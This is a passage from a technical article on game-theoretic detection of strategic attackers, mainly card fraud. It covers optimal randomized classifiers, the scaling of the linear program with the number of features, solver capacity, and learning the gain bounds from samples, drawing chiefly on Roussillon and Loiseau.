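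Dritsoula and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds all equilibria by trying each possible starting point. Most defenders need only one min-max strategy, which the rule with weights finds in a single pass through the sorted rewards.

If each hit is worth 2 instead of 1, the best attack earns 200 undetected and 80 when caught. No defence can push the gain bound below 80, and the weights don't force it any higher. The defender then flags 100 hits every time, but the intruder almost always chooses 100 hits anyway and still gains 80. Dritsoula and colleagues describe this behaviour for intruders whose rewards are large compared with what they lose when caught.

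They also varied the cost of a false alarm and found that the attacker's expected payoff rises in steps. In the example, G stays at 23 for any cost between about 115 and 158. They conclude that the attacker needs only a rough estimate of this cost. A rough estimate is also enough for the defender, whose strategy depends on the cost only through G.

The defender flags 100 hits with probability only 0.64, although a normal user practically never produces that many. Dritsoula and colleagues call it somewhat counter-intuitive that the defender puts weight on rules that almost never raise an alarm. The reason is that always flagging 100 hits would not hurt a rational intruder, who can get 23 from any reward between 23 and 99. A real defender should still always flag rewards of 40 or more, because some intruders will not calculate as carefully as the model assumes, and doing so adds at most 0.0004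 to an expected loss of about 5.1.

### The card-fraud illustration

In the card game of Roussillon and Loiseau, the stake is the payment amount and a false alarm costs ℓ times as much, so the weight of a payment is (1 − p_a) ℓ times its share of normal payments. With p_a = 0.00172, the optimal G is the amount that a share of about

0.00172 / ℓ

of normal payments exceed. Above G, the bank flags a payment of A euros with probability 1 − G/A, so a thief can expect G euros from any of these amounts.

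The data come from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) and cover two days with 492 frauds. ℓ times the number of normal payments above G may be at most 492. For ℓ = 0.006, that allows up to 82,000 normal payments above G. The bank can find the bound on G by sorting the payments by amount.

Since π(700) = 1 − G/700, a value of G can be calculated from each detection probability that Roussillon and Loiseau report for a payment of 700 euros.

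| ℓ | Share of normal payments above G | Reported π for 700 euros | Implied G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 29% | about 0.9 | about 70 euros |
| 0.074 | 2.3% | about 0.1 | about 630 euros |

A twelvefold increase in the cost of a false alarm thus raises the thief's expected gain about ninefold. If ℓ is below about 0.0017, the allowed share is more than 100 per cent, so G falls to 0 and the bank blocks every payment. Roussillon and Loiseau found the same behaviour in a similar test game with artificial payment data, where the defender classifies everything as an attack at ℓ = 0.001.

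A more general method based on linear programming took up to 15 minutes on a laptop to compute the strategies for the real data. For a single attacker type, sorting the 284,807 payments gives the strategy in well under a second.

The illustration does not show that the strategy would have stopped real fraud, because Roussillon and Loiseau replaced each recorded fraud with a simulated attacker who chooses the best amount. The recorded frauds only determine the attack rate. They describe the set-up as an illustration that is not ready for practical use. For example, at ℓ = 0.006, the bank would block half of all payments of 140 euros, which few customers would tolerate. A realistic model would have a higher false-alarm cost and use more than the payment amount.

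The payment amount is nearly continuous, but the bank does not need to bin it, because the rule only requires the share of normal payments above each amount. Roussillon and Loiseau extend Proposition 1 to continuous features. In their version, the sum over vectors becomes an integral, and the stakes must stay above some positive number so that the detection probability does not change too abruptly between similar inputs.

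### Why rarer attackers get away with more

Suppose we add a second type of thief to the four-vector example. This thief gains 4, 2, 1 and 1 from 00, 01, 10 and 11, perhaps because only inconspicuous purchases are useful to them. A caught thief of either type gets 0, and each type makes up half of all thieves.

Lowering G_1 by 1 now reduces the expected loss to thieves by only p_a p_1 = 0.1, because only half of the thieves gain less. The false-alarm weights have not changed, so lowering G_1 from 5 to 2 still adds 0.056 per unit to the false-alarm loss. That is less than 0.1, so the reduction is worthwhile, but going below 2 would add 0.296 per unit. Lowering G_2 below 4 would require flagging 00, which half of normal customers send. This would add 0.8/4 = 0.2 per unit to the false-alarm loss and reduce the expected loss to thieves by only 0.1. The optimum is therefore G = (2, 4), and π remains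 (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The second type uses 00, so it is never detected.

If the first type's share falls to 0.2, lowering G_1 saves 0.04 per unit, which is no longer enough to offset the cost of 0.056 per unit for going below 5. The bound therefore rises to 5, and the bank flags only 11, half of the time.

| Share of the first type | G_1 | G_2 | π for 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.28 | 2 | 4 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
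| 0.04 to 0.28 | 5 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| below 0.04 | 10 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Rarer attackers do better because restraining a type takes the same number of false alarms however few attackers belong to it, while the losses prevented shrink with their number. In effect, each type has its own budget of p_a p_i in place of p_a. The defender can apply the one-type rule to each type with this budget. If the types end up constraining different vectors, the result is optimal for the whole game because U^D is concave.

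Roussillon and Loiseau observed the effect in their test game, which uses whole numbers from 0 to 100. The first type, described earlier, earns r if undetected, so it prefers high numbers. The second type earns 100 − r if undetected, so it prefers low ones. If caught, it loses 300 minus 30 times the last digit of r. The separate budgets give the following bounds.

| Mix of attackers | G_1 | G_2 |
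|---|---|---|
| only the first type | 23 | none |
| half of each | 24 | 83 |
| 95% first type, 5% second type | 23 | 87 |
| only the second type | none | 82 |

Being rare helps an attacker only a little in this game. The second type gains 5 more when it is one attacker in twenty than when it is the only type. An attacker's gain depends much more on how far its favourite vectors overlap with normal behaviour. Normal inputs cluster around 20, so the second type can hide among them and still gain more than 80, while the first type has to give up most of its possible gain.

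Rarity does not help an attacker type when a common type wants the same vectors. Suppose that 5 per cent of the thieves in the four-vector example gain 7 from the vector 11 and 0.5 from any other, and the rest are ordinary thieves. The rare thieves have a budget of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and 11 has a weight of 0.08/7 = 0.0114 for them. If the bank considered only the rare thieves, it would not flag 11, and they would gain 7. But the bank flags 11 with probability 0.8 because of the ordinary thieves, so the rare thieves can expect to gain only 1.4.

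Here the separate budgets give the wrong answer for the rare type, so the defender should solve the linear program or maximise U^D over all the bounds together. The example also contradicts a remark by Roussillon and Loiseau that the optimal bounds always equal the undetected gain of some vector, because no vector has an undetected gain of 1.4 for the rare thieves. The remark is true for one type, unless G is at its lowest attainable value.

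### How simple the optimal classifiers are

Theorem 1 of Roussillon and Loiseau states that, for some G, the defender can reach the equilibrium payoff using only classifiers that flag v when π_G(v) ≥ t, with t between 0 and 1. This follows from Proposition 1 together with the random threshold. The formula for π_G adds an interpretation. For t above 0, the classifier flags v exactly when at least one type satisfies

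U_i^u(v) − t S_i(v) ≥ G_i.

The rule flags an input if some attacker would still gain at least the bound from it when caught with probability t. If gains and stakes are linear functions of the features, the condition for each attacker type is a linear classifier, and the defender flags the input if any of these classifiers does. With other payoffs, linear classifiers may do worse.

The theorem generalises the 2017 result that thresholds on the attacker's reward are enough. When the stake varies, a vector with a higher gain can need a lower detection probability. In the test game with only the first type, the defender flags vector 30 with probability 0.23 but vector 39 with probability 0.05, because an attacker caught with 39 loses 270. A mixture of thresholds on the gain would have to flag 39 at least as often as 30.

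Roussillon and Loiseau measure the simplicity of these classifiers by their Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of vectors that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. This dimension is |V| if the defender may use all 2^|V| classifiers. It is 1 for the thresholds on a given π_G, because a threshold that flags one vector also flags every vector with a higher π_G.

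They take this as a sign that strategic attackers make the defender's learning problem easier. If attacks followed a fixed distribution, the best classifier would compare each vector's frequency among attacks with its frequency among normal inputs, and it could have any shape. When attackers respond to the defence, the payoffs determine the best classifier's shape except for the m numbers in G. The defender can estimate these from a sample of past inputs and then calculate π_G(v) even for vectors outside the sample.

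The VC dimension of 1 overstates the simplification somewhat, because it applies to a fixed G, which the defender does not know in advance. The ranking of the vectors by detection probability can change with G. Suppose there is one attacker type and two vectors. Vector a has an undetected gain of 1 and a stake of 1, and vector b has a gain of 2 and a stake of 10. At G = 0, the detection probabilities are 1 for a and 0.2 for b, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only a. At G = 1, they are 0 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 flags only b. Other thresholds flag both or neither, so the classifiers for all values of G together can label the two vectors in every possible way and have a VC dimension of at least 2.

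## How the program grows with the number of features

The linear program has one detection probability for each feature vector, and each additional binary feature doubles the number of vectors. With k binary features and m attacker types, the program has 2^k + m variables and m · 2^k payoff constraints. The table gives these counts for four attacker types, and the memory needed to store the list π at 8 bytes per number.

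| Binary features | Vectors | Payoff constraints | Memory for π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes |
| 19 | 524,288 | 2,097,152 | 4 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 8.8 terabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 9 petabytes |

Fifty yes-or-no questions about an input is not a lot. A spam filter that checks for 50 words already needs the last row.

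### Cutting continuous features into bins

Numerical features enlarge the program more than binary features do because each needs several bins. The card data of Roussillon and Loiseau contain 28 anonymised numerical features. With ten bins each, they give 10^28 vectors, about as many as 93 binary features would. With three bins each there are 2.3 × 10^13 vectors, and with two bins 268 million. Only the two-bin program is small enough to write down, but it reduces every measurement to "high" or "low".

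Coarse binning raises the defender's loss by at most p_a δ compared with the best strategy on the original features, where δ is the largest amount by which any attacker type's gain or loss varies within one bin. The defender can stay within this bound by giving each bin the average of the best strategy's detection probabilities, weighting normal inputs by their false-alarm loss. This keeps the total false-alarm loss the same. The average is at least as high as the lowest probability in the bin, so an attacker can gain at most δ more than before.

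Binning a single feature loses little. At the attack rate in the card data, sorting payments into 10-euro bins costs the bank at most 1.7 cents per payment. With many features, the variations in gain add up. If each of 28 features can change the gain by 1 over its whole range, the gain can vary by 2.8 within one cell of a grid with ten bins per feature. Halving δ requires halving the width of every bin, which multiplies the number of vectors by 2^28, or about 268 million.

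Merging vectors with identical payoffs helps only if the payoffs don't depend on most of the features. The card example meets this condition because the thief's gain depends only on the amount.

### What solvers can handle

The traditional methods scale poorly to very large programs. *D-PDLP* (2026) notes that the simplex method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, and that interior-point methods depend on matrix factorisations that are hard to spread over many processors. Solvers for the largest programs now use first-order methods, which only multiply the constraint matrix by vectors. A leading example is PDLP, which *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes as a general-purpose solver built on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method.

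In the detection program, this method keeps a trial list π, trial gain bounds G_i and trial attack weights y_i(v), the variables of the dual. Each step makes small corrections to all of them:

- It raises π(v) if the defender's surplus from flagging v is positive, lowers it if the surplus is negative, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1.
- It raises G_i if the weights of type i add up to more than p_a p_i, and lowers it if they add up to less.
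- It raises y_i(v) if v would earn a type-i attacker more than G_i, and otherwise lowers it, though never below 0. For this comparison it extrapolates π and G a little beyond their new values.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are good at such work because they can update huge numbers of entries in parallel. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a refined version for GPUs, and *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) spreads its method over many machines so that none has to hold the whole program during the solve. This distributed version solved a synthetic transport problem with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes on 76 GPUs. To the authors' knowledge, this is the largest solution from a general GPU solver that has also passed a separate check.

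The next table compares their programs with detection programs for four attacker types. A nonzero is a coefficient that the solver has to store, and each payoff constraint has two. All numbers are in billions.

| Program | Variables | Constraints | Nonzeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest instance of Google's PDLP benchmark | 1.2 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Largest checked solve | 13.6 | 0.002 | 40.8 |
| Detection, 30 features | 1.1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
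| Detection, 31 features | 2.1 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Detection, 32 features | 4.3 | 17.2 | 34.4 |

A solver of this kind stores vectors for both variables and constraints. These vectors have a total of 10.7 billion entries at 31 features, fewer than in the largest checked solve, and 21.5 billion at 32 features, more than in that solve. The present limit for four types is therefore probably around 31 binary features, if the solver converges. It may not, because difficulty depends on more than size. One benchmark instance with only 125 million nonzeros took eight hours on eight GPUs, and a harder instance of the same size remained unsolved.

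At this scale, "solved" can also mean solved approximately. For most of the Google benchmark, Deza and colleagues accept a relative gap of up to 1 per cent between the values of the program and its dual. For the larger runs, they require a gap of at most one in a million. A defender can use the lower and upper bounds computed from the dual to see how far such an answer may be from the optimum.

Faster machines raise the limit very little, because doubling the capacity adds only one binary feature. The largest checked solve has 6.4 times as many nonzeros as the largest benchmark instance, which allows fewer than three extra features. Eight GPUs solved that benchmark instance in 593 seconds, while an earlier study took 21 hours on ordinary processors. This speed-up of about 128 times allows seven more features if the running time grows in proportion to the program's size. Deza and colleagues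 also mention ECLIPSE, a specialised solver for web applications that handled 10^12 variables. A detection program with that many variables has about 40 features.

Memory use also grows quickly with the number of features. Their solver uses 24 bytes per nonzero, so the matrix for 40 features and four types takes 211 terabytes, which would fill about 1,400 of the largest GPUs in their cluster. For 50 features, it would fill 1.4 million.

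### Two variables per constraint

The detection program does have one convenient property. Written as

G_i + S_i(v) π(v) ≥ U_i^u(v),

each payoff constraint contains two variables, and each bound on π(v) contains one. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Linear Programs*, proved that programs with at most two variables per inequality have a strongly polynomial algorithm. This means that the number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, whatever the size of the coefficients, and that the numbers in the calculation do not become too long. Their theorem covers the dual as well, so it also yields the attackers' strategy.

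Known polynomial-time methods for general linear programs may need more steps when the data have more digits. Whether every linear program has a strongly polynomial algorithm is an open question on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century. Dadush and colleagues settled the question for programs with at most two variables per constraint, which include the detection program. Allowing three variables would cover the general case, since one can rewrite any linear program with at most three per constraint. The detection program needs only two because each type has its own gain bound. If it used a single variable for the defender's worst-case payoff instead, its constraints would contain many variables.

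The algorithm is an interior-point method, which follows a curve through the feasible solutions towards the optimum. The number of steps depends on how many straight pieces a path needs to stay close to this curve. That number can be exponential in general, but it is polynomial with two variables per inequality. The 2024 paper is a conference version. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument for finding a starting point and for keeping the numbers in the computation short, but leaves the bound on the number of pieces to a companion manuscript still in preparation.

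*Generalized Flow in Nearly-linear Time on Moderately Dense Graphs* (Jiang, Kapralov and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast method for solving the dual approximately. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method's running time grows as m + n^1.5, where m is the number of constraints and n is the number of variables. With a few attacker types, the n^1.5 term dominates, and each additional binary feature multiplies it by about 2.8.

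All these guarantees are polynomial in |V|, which is exponential in k. They describe how hard the program is to solve once it has been written down. A defender with 50 features cannot write it down because the list π is too long to store, nobody knows P0 for each vector, and the attacker's best vector may be hard to find. These problems are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others and has a different remedy.

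### Storing the strategy

Storage is the easiest problem to overcome, because the defender can apply the formula for π_G to each input as it arrives and doesn't need to store the whole list.

Calculating the gain bounds doesn't require storing the list either. U^D(G) is a sum over vectors, so a computer can go through them one at a time, adding each term to the total and discarding the vector. Standard methods for maximising a concave function of a few variables need a number of passes that depends on m and the desired accuracy, but not on |V|. This solves the memory problem, but each pass must still go through every vector. At a billion vectors per second, one pass takes about a second for 30 features, 13 days for 50, and 300 billion years for 28 features with ten bins each.

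A more general result says that large games never need complicated mixtures, as long as a small error is acceptable. Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that if the opponent has c pure strategies, a player can get within ε of the value of the game by choosing uniformly from a list of about

ln(c) / (2ε²)

pure strategies. Here ε is a fraction of the difference between the highest and the lowest payoff, and the list may contain repetitions.

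Their proof draws the list at random from the player's optimal mixture. The average result of n draws against any one reply by the opponent is worse than the game's value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). If n exceeds the number above, this probability is below 1/c, so the expected number of replies that cause such a shortfall is less than 1, and at least one list must have no such replies.

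In the detection game with 50 features and four types, the attackers have 2^200 combinations of vectors. For ε = 0.05, a list of about 27,700 classifiers is enough, and its length grows only in proportion to the number of features. But the result doesn't limit the size of each classifier. An arbitrary classifier for 50 binary features is a table of 2^50 labels, which takes up 141 terabytes. Finding the list by the proof's method also requires already knowing the optimal mixture.

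Thresholding π_G requires fewer classifiers. The defender can draw the threshold t from n evenly spaced values, 1/(2n), 3/(2n), …, (2n − 1)/(2n), instead of from the whole interval. Every detection probability is then within 1/(2n) of the intended one, so ten classifiers keep the error to at most 0.05 for any number of features. In the four-vector example, the five thresholds 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 reproduce the optimal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 exactly.

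### Estimating the normal distribution

The program also needs P0(v) for every vector, and no realistic sample is large enough to supply it. If 2^50 vectors were equally common among normal inputs, a defender would have to collect about 4 × 10^16 inputs on average to see each vector at least once, whereas the card data contain fewer than 300,000 inputs.

The obvious substitute is the empirical distribution, which sets P0(v) to the share of v in the sample. Most vectors then have a P0 of 0, so flagging them adds no penalty to the objective. The formula for π_G still gives the lowest detection probability that keeps attackers within their bounds, but any higher value up to 1 gives the same objective. A simplex solver tends to return a value at one end of this range, and an interior-point solver a value inside it.

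Suppose there are 20 binary features and all 2^20 vectors are equally common among normal inputs. An undetected attack earns 2 with a tenth of the vectors and 1 with the rest. Detection lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 for any attack, a false alarm lowers the defender's payoff by 1, and p_a is 0.2. The best strategy flags the more profitable vectors with probability 0.5, which limits the expected gain from any attack to 1. The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, and the defender's payoff is −0.24.

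If the defender uses a sample of 100,000 normal inputs instead of the true P0, about 91 per cent of new legitimate users will have a vector that never occurs in the sample.

| Solution | False-alarm rate in the sample | False-alarm rate for new users | Defender's real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest optimal π | about 5% | 5% | −0.24 |
| highest optimal π | about 5% | 91% | −0.93 |

Both solutions have the same objective value, so the solver gives no warning. The highest π blocks nearly every new customer and is worse than flagging everyone, which would give −0.8.

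The defender can fix this with one line of code that keeps the solver's gain bounds, discards its π, and recomputes the probabilities with the formula for π_G. The gain bounds are sound because vectors with no false-alarm cost add nothing to the objective, whatever their probabilities. Adding a tiny false-alarm cost to every vector has much the same effect, but it requires including the unseen vectors in the program, and with 50 features there are too many to include.

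With π_G, the defender needs only the average false-alarm loss under P0, not the probability of each vector. That average is far easier to estimate from a sample than 2^50 separate probabilities.

### When a formula gives the gains

With many features, there are too many gains to list one by one, so they have to come from a formula or a piece of code, which can be short even if V is huge. There is probably no algorithm that finds an exact solution in time that depends on the length of the formula instead of the number of vectors.

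The proof uses the game from the last example, with a logical formula f that determines which vectors are more profitable, where f(v) = 1 if v makes f true and 0 otherwise. There is one attacker type, P0 is uniform, p_a = 0.2 and C = 1. The undetected gain is 1 + f(v) and the detected loss is 1 − f(v), so the detection stake is always 2. Let q be the share of all vectors that make f true.

The rule for one attacker type gives each vector a weight of 0.8 / (2 · 2^k), so their total weight is 0.4. The optimal G is the smallest attainable bound for which the vectors whose undetected gain exceeds G have a total weight of at most p_a = 0.2.

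- For G below 1, every vector has a higher gain, and 0.4 is too much.
- For G between 1 and 2, including 1 itself, only the vectors that make f true have a higher gain. They weigh 0.4q, which is at most 0.2 exactly when q is at most 1/2.
- For G = 2, no vector has a higher gain.

The smallest optimal G is therefore 2 if f is true on more than half of all vectors, and 1 otherwise. Deciding which case holds is a standard complete problem for the class PP, so computing G is PP-hard. PP contains NP, and few researchers expect PP-hard problems to have polynomial-time algorithms.

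The value of the game gives away even more. It equals −0.2 − 0.4q if q is at most 1/2, and −0.4 otherwise. Anyone who could compute it exactly could count how many vectors make a given formula true. (If the formula is true too often, adding one more feature and requiring it to be 1 halves the share.)

All vectors with the same value of f have the same payoffs, so the defender can merge them and solve a program with only two vectors. The difficulty lies in counting exactly how many normal inputs belong to each, rather than in storage. An approximate answer is easy to get, because a random sample of normal inputs gives a good estimate of q, and a small error lowers the payoff only slightly. For example, if q is 0.51 and the defender wrongly chooses G = 1, the payoff is −0.404 instead of −0.400.

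### Other games with short descriptions

Computer scientists have studied the same question for zero-sum games in general. A game is succinct if a small circuit computes the payoff for any pair of pure strategies, even though the full matrix is exponentially large. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, note that computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete, which means that provably no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor had published this result in 1995. Ianovski (2014), in *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete*, showed that the problem is still EXP-complete when a logical formula replaces the circuit.

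These results do not apply directly to the detection game, because every pure strategy in a succinct game has a short description, while describing one of the 2^(2^k) classifiers takes 2^k bits. The example above also looks easier than the general case. A computer can solve it with little memory by trying the vectors in turn and counting, and most researchers doubt that EXP-complete problems can be solved with so little memory.

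Approximation makes succinct games easier too. Fortnow and colleagues found an algorithm that computes near-optimal strategies in polynomial time, given a solver for NP problems. It simulates many rounds of the game. After each round, one player shifts probability away from the pure strategies that did worse against the opponent's last move, and the average of that player's mixed strategies over all rounds approaches an optimal strategy. With n pure strategies and losses between 0 and 1, the error after T rounds is at most 3√(ln n / T).

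About 125,000 rounds are enough for an attacker with 2^50 vectors and an error of 0.05. There are too many attacker probabilities to write down, but the opponent's past moves determine them, so the algorithm stores those moves instead. It needs the NP solver to draw a strategy at random from these probabilities without writing them out.

### Finding the attacker's best vector

Sampling normal inputs gives little information about rare vectors, and an attacker may need only one of them. A small change to the game makes this an obstacle even to approximate solutions. A caught attacker now gains 1 if its vector makes f true and 0 otherwise. An undetected attacker still gains 1 + f(v), p_a is now 0.5, and the defender loses 0.1 for each false alarm.

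If any vector makes f true, the attacker can use it and gain at least 1 whatever the defender does, so the defender gets at most −0.5. If no vector does, the defender can flag everything and get −0.05, losing only from false alarms. Estimating the value to within 0.2 therefore decides whether f can be true, which is the original NP-complete problem. As few as one vector in 2^50 may make f true, and a sample of normal inputs is unlikely to contain it.

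Roussillon and Loiseau avoid this problem by assuming that the defender knows the lowest attainable bound for each type, which is the most that the type can gain when always caught. In the modified game, this bound is 1 or 0 depending on f. They concede that the bound is hard to find for arbitrary payoffs but expect it to be easy to find in many applications. In card fraud, for example, a blocked payment earns nothing, so the bound is 0. Once the defender knows these bounds, it can use π_G for any attainable G without searching for the best attack, because π_G already keeps the gain from every vector within the bounds. A defender who uses another detection rule, or who generates constraints one at a time, has to search for the best attack.

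## Learning the strategy from samples or from feedback

A defender who cannot list all the vectors still needs to find only m numbers, the gain bounds G_1, ..., G_m. The best bounds depend on how often each attacker type appears and on an average false-alarm loss, and past inputs contain information about both. Roussillon and Loiseau give a training method for defenders who have records and an online method for those who must learn as inputs arrive.

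### Training on a sample

The training method treats the payoff U^D(G) as an average over random inputs. If an input comes from a type-i attacker, count a loss of G_i. If it is a normal input v, count C(v) π_G(v), the expected cost of a false alarm. The average of these losses over all inputs is −U^D(G). Sample average approximation replaces it by the average over N recorded inputs and looks for the G that makes this smallest. (The printed formula lacks the minus signs, so anyone who followed it literally would maximise the defender's loss.)

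The defender proceeds as follows.

1. Collect N inputs at random and label each as normal or with the type of its attacker. Let N_i be the number from type i, and let v_1, ..., v_n be the normal ones.
2. Give each normal input v_j a variable π_j ≥ 0 and each type a variable G_i, limited to the range from the lowest attainable bound to the largest undetected gain.
3. Minimise (1/N) [Σ_i N_i G_i + Σ_j C(v_j) π_j] subject to G_i ≥ U_i^u(v_j) − π_j S_i(v_j) for every type i and every normal input v_j.
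4. Keep the bounds G and discard the π_j. When a new input v arrives, compute π_G(v) and flag v with that probability.

The linear program has at most N + m variables and mN payoff constraints, however many vectors there are.

Suppose that in the four-vector example a bank draws 100 inputs and gets 18 attacks and 82 normal inputs, of which 45 have the vector 00, 21 have 01, 13 have 10 and 3 have 11. The false-alarm weights of 11 and 10 add up to 0.058, and including 01 raises the total to 0.268. The attack share of 0.18 lies between these totals, so the program returns G = 2, the correct value. It estimates the bank's payoff as −0.564 instead of −0.608, but the strategy is exactly right. If the sample contained no normal 11, the bank would still flag an 11 with probability 0.8, because the formula uses only G and the thief's payoffs.

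The program uses the number of recorded attacks of each type but ignores their vectors, since attackers will change them.

The defender no longer needs to know P0, p_a or the shares p_i, but still needs the range of each G_i and a way to compute C(v), U_i^u(v) and U_i^d(v) for any observed vector v. Without the lower end of the range, the program could return a bound that no defence can enforce. The labels also have to be correct. An attack recorded as normal raises G in two ways, by lowering the count of attacks and by raising the apparent cost of false alarms.

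### Why the number of vectors drops out

With a single attacker type, the program applies the sorting rule from earlier to the sample. It chooses the smallest attainable G for which

(1/N) Σ C(v_j)/S(v_j) ≤ N_1/N,

where the sum covers the normal inputs whose undetected gain exceeds G. The left-hand side is a weighted share of the inputs in the tail above G, and the right-hand side is the share of attacks. A pollster can estimate the share of households with an income above some level from a thousand answers without knowing how many different incomes exist. For the same reason, the error here shrinks like 1/√N whether V has four vectors or 2^50.

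An error in these shares has a limited effect on the payoff. The difference between the two sides is the slope of the loss as G changes. If the estimated slope is wrong by at most δ everywhere, using the learned G instead of the best G increases the defender's loss by at most δ times the distance between them.

The card game makes the connection to statistics very direct. Its expected loss is

p_a G + (1 − p_a) ℓ · E[max(A − G, 0)],

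where A is the amount of a random normal payment. This is the newsvendor problem from operations research, in which a shop orders G newspapers at a cost of p_a each before it knows the demand A, and loses (1 − p_a)ℓ for every customer it has to turn away. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) notes that sample average approximation solves this problem by taking a quantile of past demand. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) proves bounds on the expected extra cost of doing so, one of which is proportional to 1/((1 − q)√n). Here n is the number of past observations and 1 − q is the share of demand above the best order. In the card game, that share is about 29 per cent for ℓ = 0.006 and 2.3 per cent for ℓ = 0.074, so this bound is some twelve times weaker when false alarms are expensive.

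Unlike the newsvendor, the bank also has to estimate the attack rate, which is the harder part when attacks are rare. With 284,315 normal payments, the chance that the estimated share above any amount is off by more than 0.3 percentage points is about 1 per cent. But there are only 492 frauds, and chance alone would typically change that number by about 22, or 4.5 per cent. At ℓ = 0.006, this shifts the share of normal payments allowed above G by 1.3 percentage points. To reduce this error, the bank needs data with more frauds, since more normal payments would hardly help.

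With several types, the sample must estimate the slope accurately in m directions instead of one, and it must include enough attacks of each type. Roussillon and Loiseau cite a worst-case result for sample average approximation that requires no special structure, in which the expected error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2). In *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, Shapiro (2003) argues that the method can be surprisingly efficient for some classes of problems, and the detection game belongs to one of these classes.

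### Finding the exact optimum

Theorem 2 of Roussillon and Loiseau concerns the chance of finding not just a good G but a perfect one. Let p_N be the probability that every G that is optimal for the sample is also optimal for the true game. Then

limsup (1/N) log(1 − p_N) < 0 as N → ∞.

In other words, once N is large enough, the chance of missing the optimum is at most e^(−βN) for some β > 0.

A random sample can give an exactly correct answer. Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello, in *On Rate of Convergence of Optimal Solutions of Monte Carlo Approximations*, explain this with the median, the number with the smallest average distance to a random quantity. If the quantity is uniform between −1 and 1, the median of 100 draws is typically off by about 0.1. If it takes only the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, the sample median is exactly 0 unless at least half of the draws are 1 or at least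 half are −1. With 100 draws, the chance of either is below 0.1 per cent.

The loss in the detection game is piecewise linear, so the optimum is at a corner, as it is for the three-valued median. The sample gives a different corner only if the slope of the sample loss has the wrong sign in one of finitely many directions. Each slope is an average of N independent numbers, and the probability that it has the wrong sign falls exponentially in N.

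In the four-vector example, the most likely mistake is choosing G = 1 instead of 2. Under a normal approximation, the chance of any mistake is about 8 per cent for 100 inputs, 0.2 per cent for 400 and a few in a million for 1,000.

The theorem gives no value for β, which could be tiny. Shapiro, Homem-de-Mello and Kim (2002) show in *Conditioning of convex piecewise linear stochastic programs* that β is roughly 1/(2κ) when the optimum is unique. The condition number κ is the variance of a single input's contribution to the slope, divided by the square of the true slope, in the relevant direction where this ratio is largest. The sample size needed to find the optimum with a given probability is roughly proportional to κ. However, the defender must already know the optimum to compute κ.

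| Attack rate in the four-vector example | Slope between G = 1 and G = 2 | κ | Cost of choosing G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.096 | 49 | 0.096 |
| 0.265 | 0.007 | about 10,000 | 0.007 |
| 0.27 | 0.0001 | about 50 million | 0.0001 |

The best G changes from 2 to 1 at an attack rate of just over 0.27. Near that rate, the slope is so flat that the bank could not identify the better value from any realistic sample. For the same reason, choosing the wrong one would add little to its loss, as the last column shows.

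In practice, the sample size needed to find the exact optimum depends on the number of vectors, while the guarantee on the payoff does not. With one type, the slope changes at each corner by the weight of the vectors there. If normal inputs spread evenly over half a million vectors with different gains, these changes are around one in a million, and the slope on at least one side of the optimum is smaller still. The formula of Shapiro and colleagues then gives a κ of the order of 10^11, and finding the exact optimum would take a sample larger than V itself.

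### Tests on two simulated games

Roussillon and Loiseau ran their tests on artificial games because measuring how good a learned strategy is requires knowing the true optimum. They report an approximation ratio, the optimal loss divided by the learned strategy's loss, as a percentage, so a perfect strategy scores 100.

The first game imitates the card example. Payments are whole numbers of euros from 0 to 25,691, which gives 25,692 vectors, and normal payments follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 88. The experiment used 300 training sets for each sample size and false-alarm factor ℓ. With 5,000 inputs, the average ratio came close to 100 per cent, but the program found the exact optimum in only about a fifth of the runs, except at ℓ = 0.001. With 284,807 inputs, the size of the real data set, it found the optimum in all ten runs for each ℓ.

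At ℓ = 0.001, the best strategy is to flag everything. The program found the optimum more often than in the other settings, but the average ratio was worse because a sample with slightly too few attacks leads to a completely different strategy. If attacks are as rare as in the card data, a sample of 5,000 inputs contains about nine on average. About 7 per cent of samples contain four or fewer, which is few enough to change the strategy.

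The game is easier than the number 25,692 implies, because nearly all normal payments under this distribution lie between 55 and 125 euros, and the program in effect covers only about 70 amounts. Even a large error in the attack rate changes G by only a few euros. Real payments vary far more, so the same error would change G by much more. The result for 5,000 inputs therefore does not carry over to the real data.

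The second game has no structure to exploit. It has four attacker types and 19 binary features, which give 524,288 possible vectors. The attack rate is 0.1, and every gain, loss and false-alarm cost is a random number between 10 and 20. The type shares and P0 are also random. For each sample size, Roussillon and Loiseau generated ten games and drew 20 training sets per game. The program did not find the exact optimum in any run, but the ratio was nearly perfect with only 100 inputs, a result they call particularly striking given the number of vectors.

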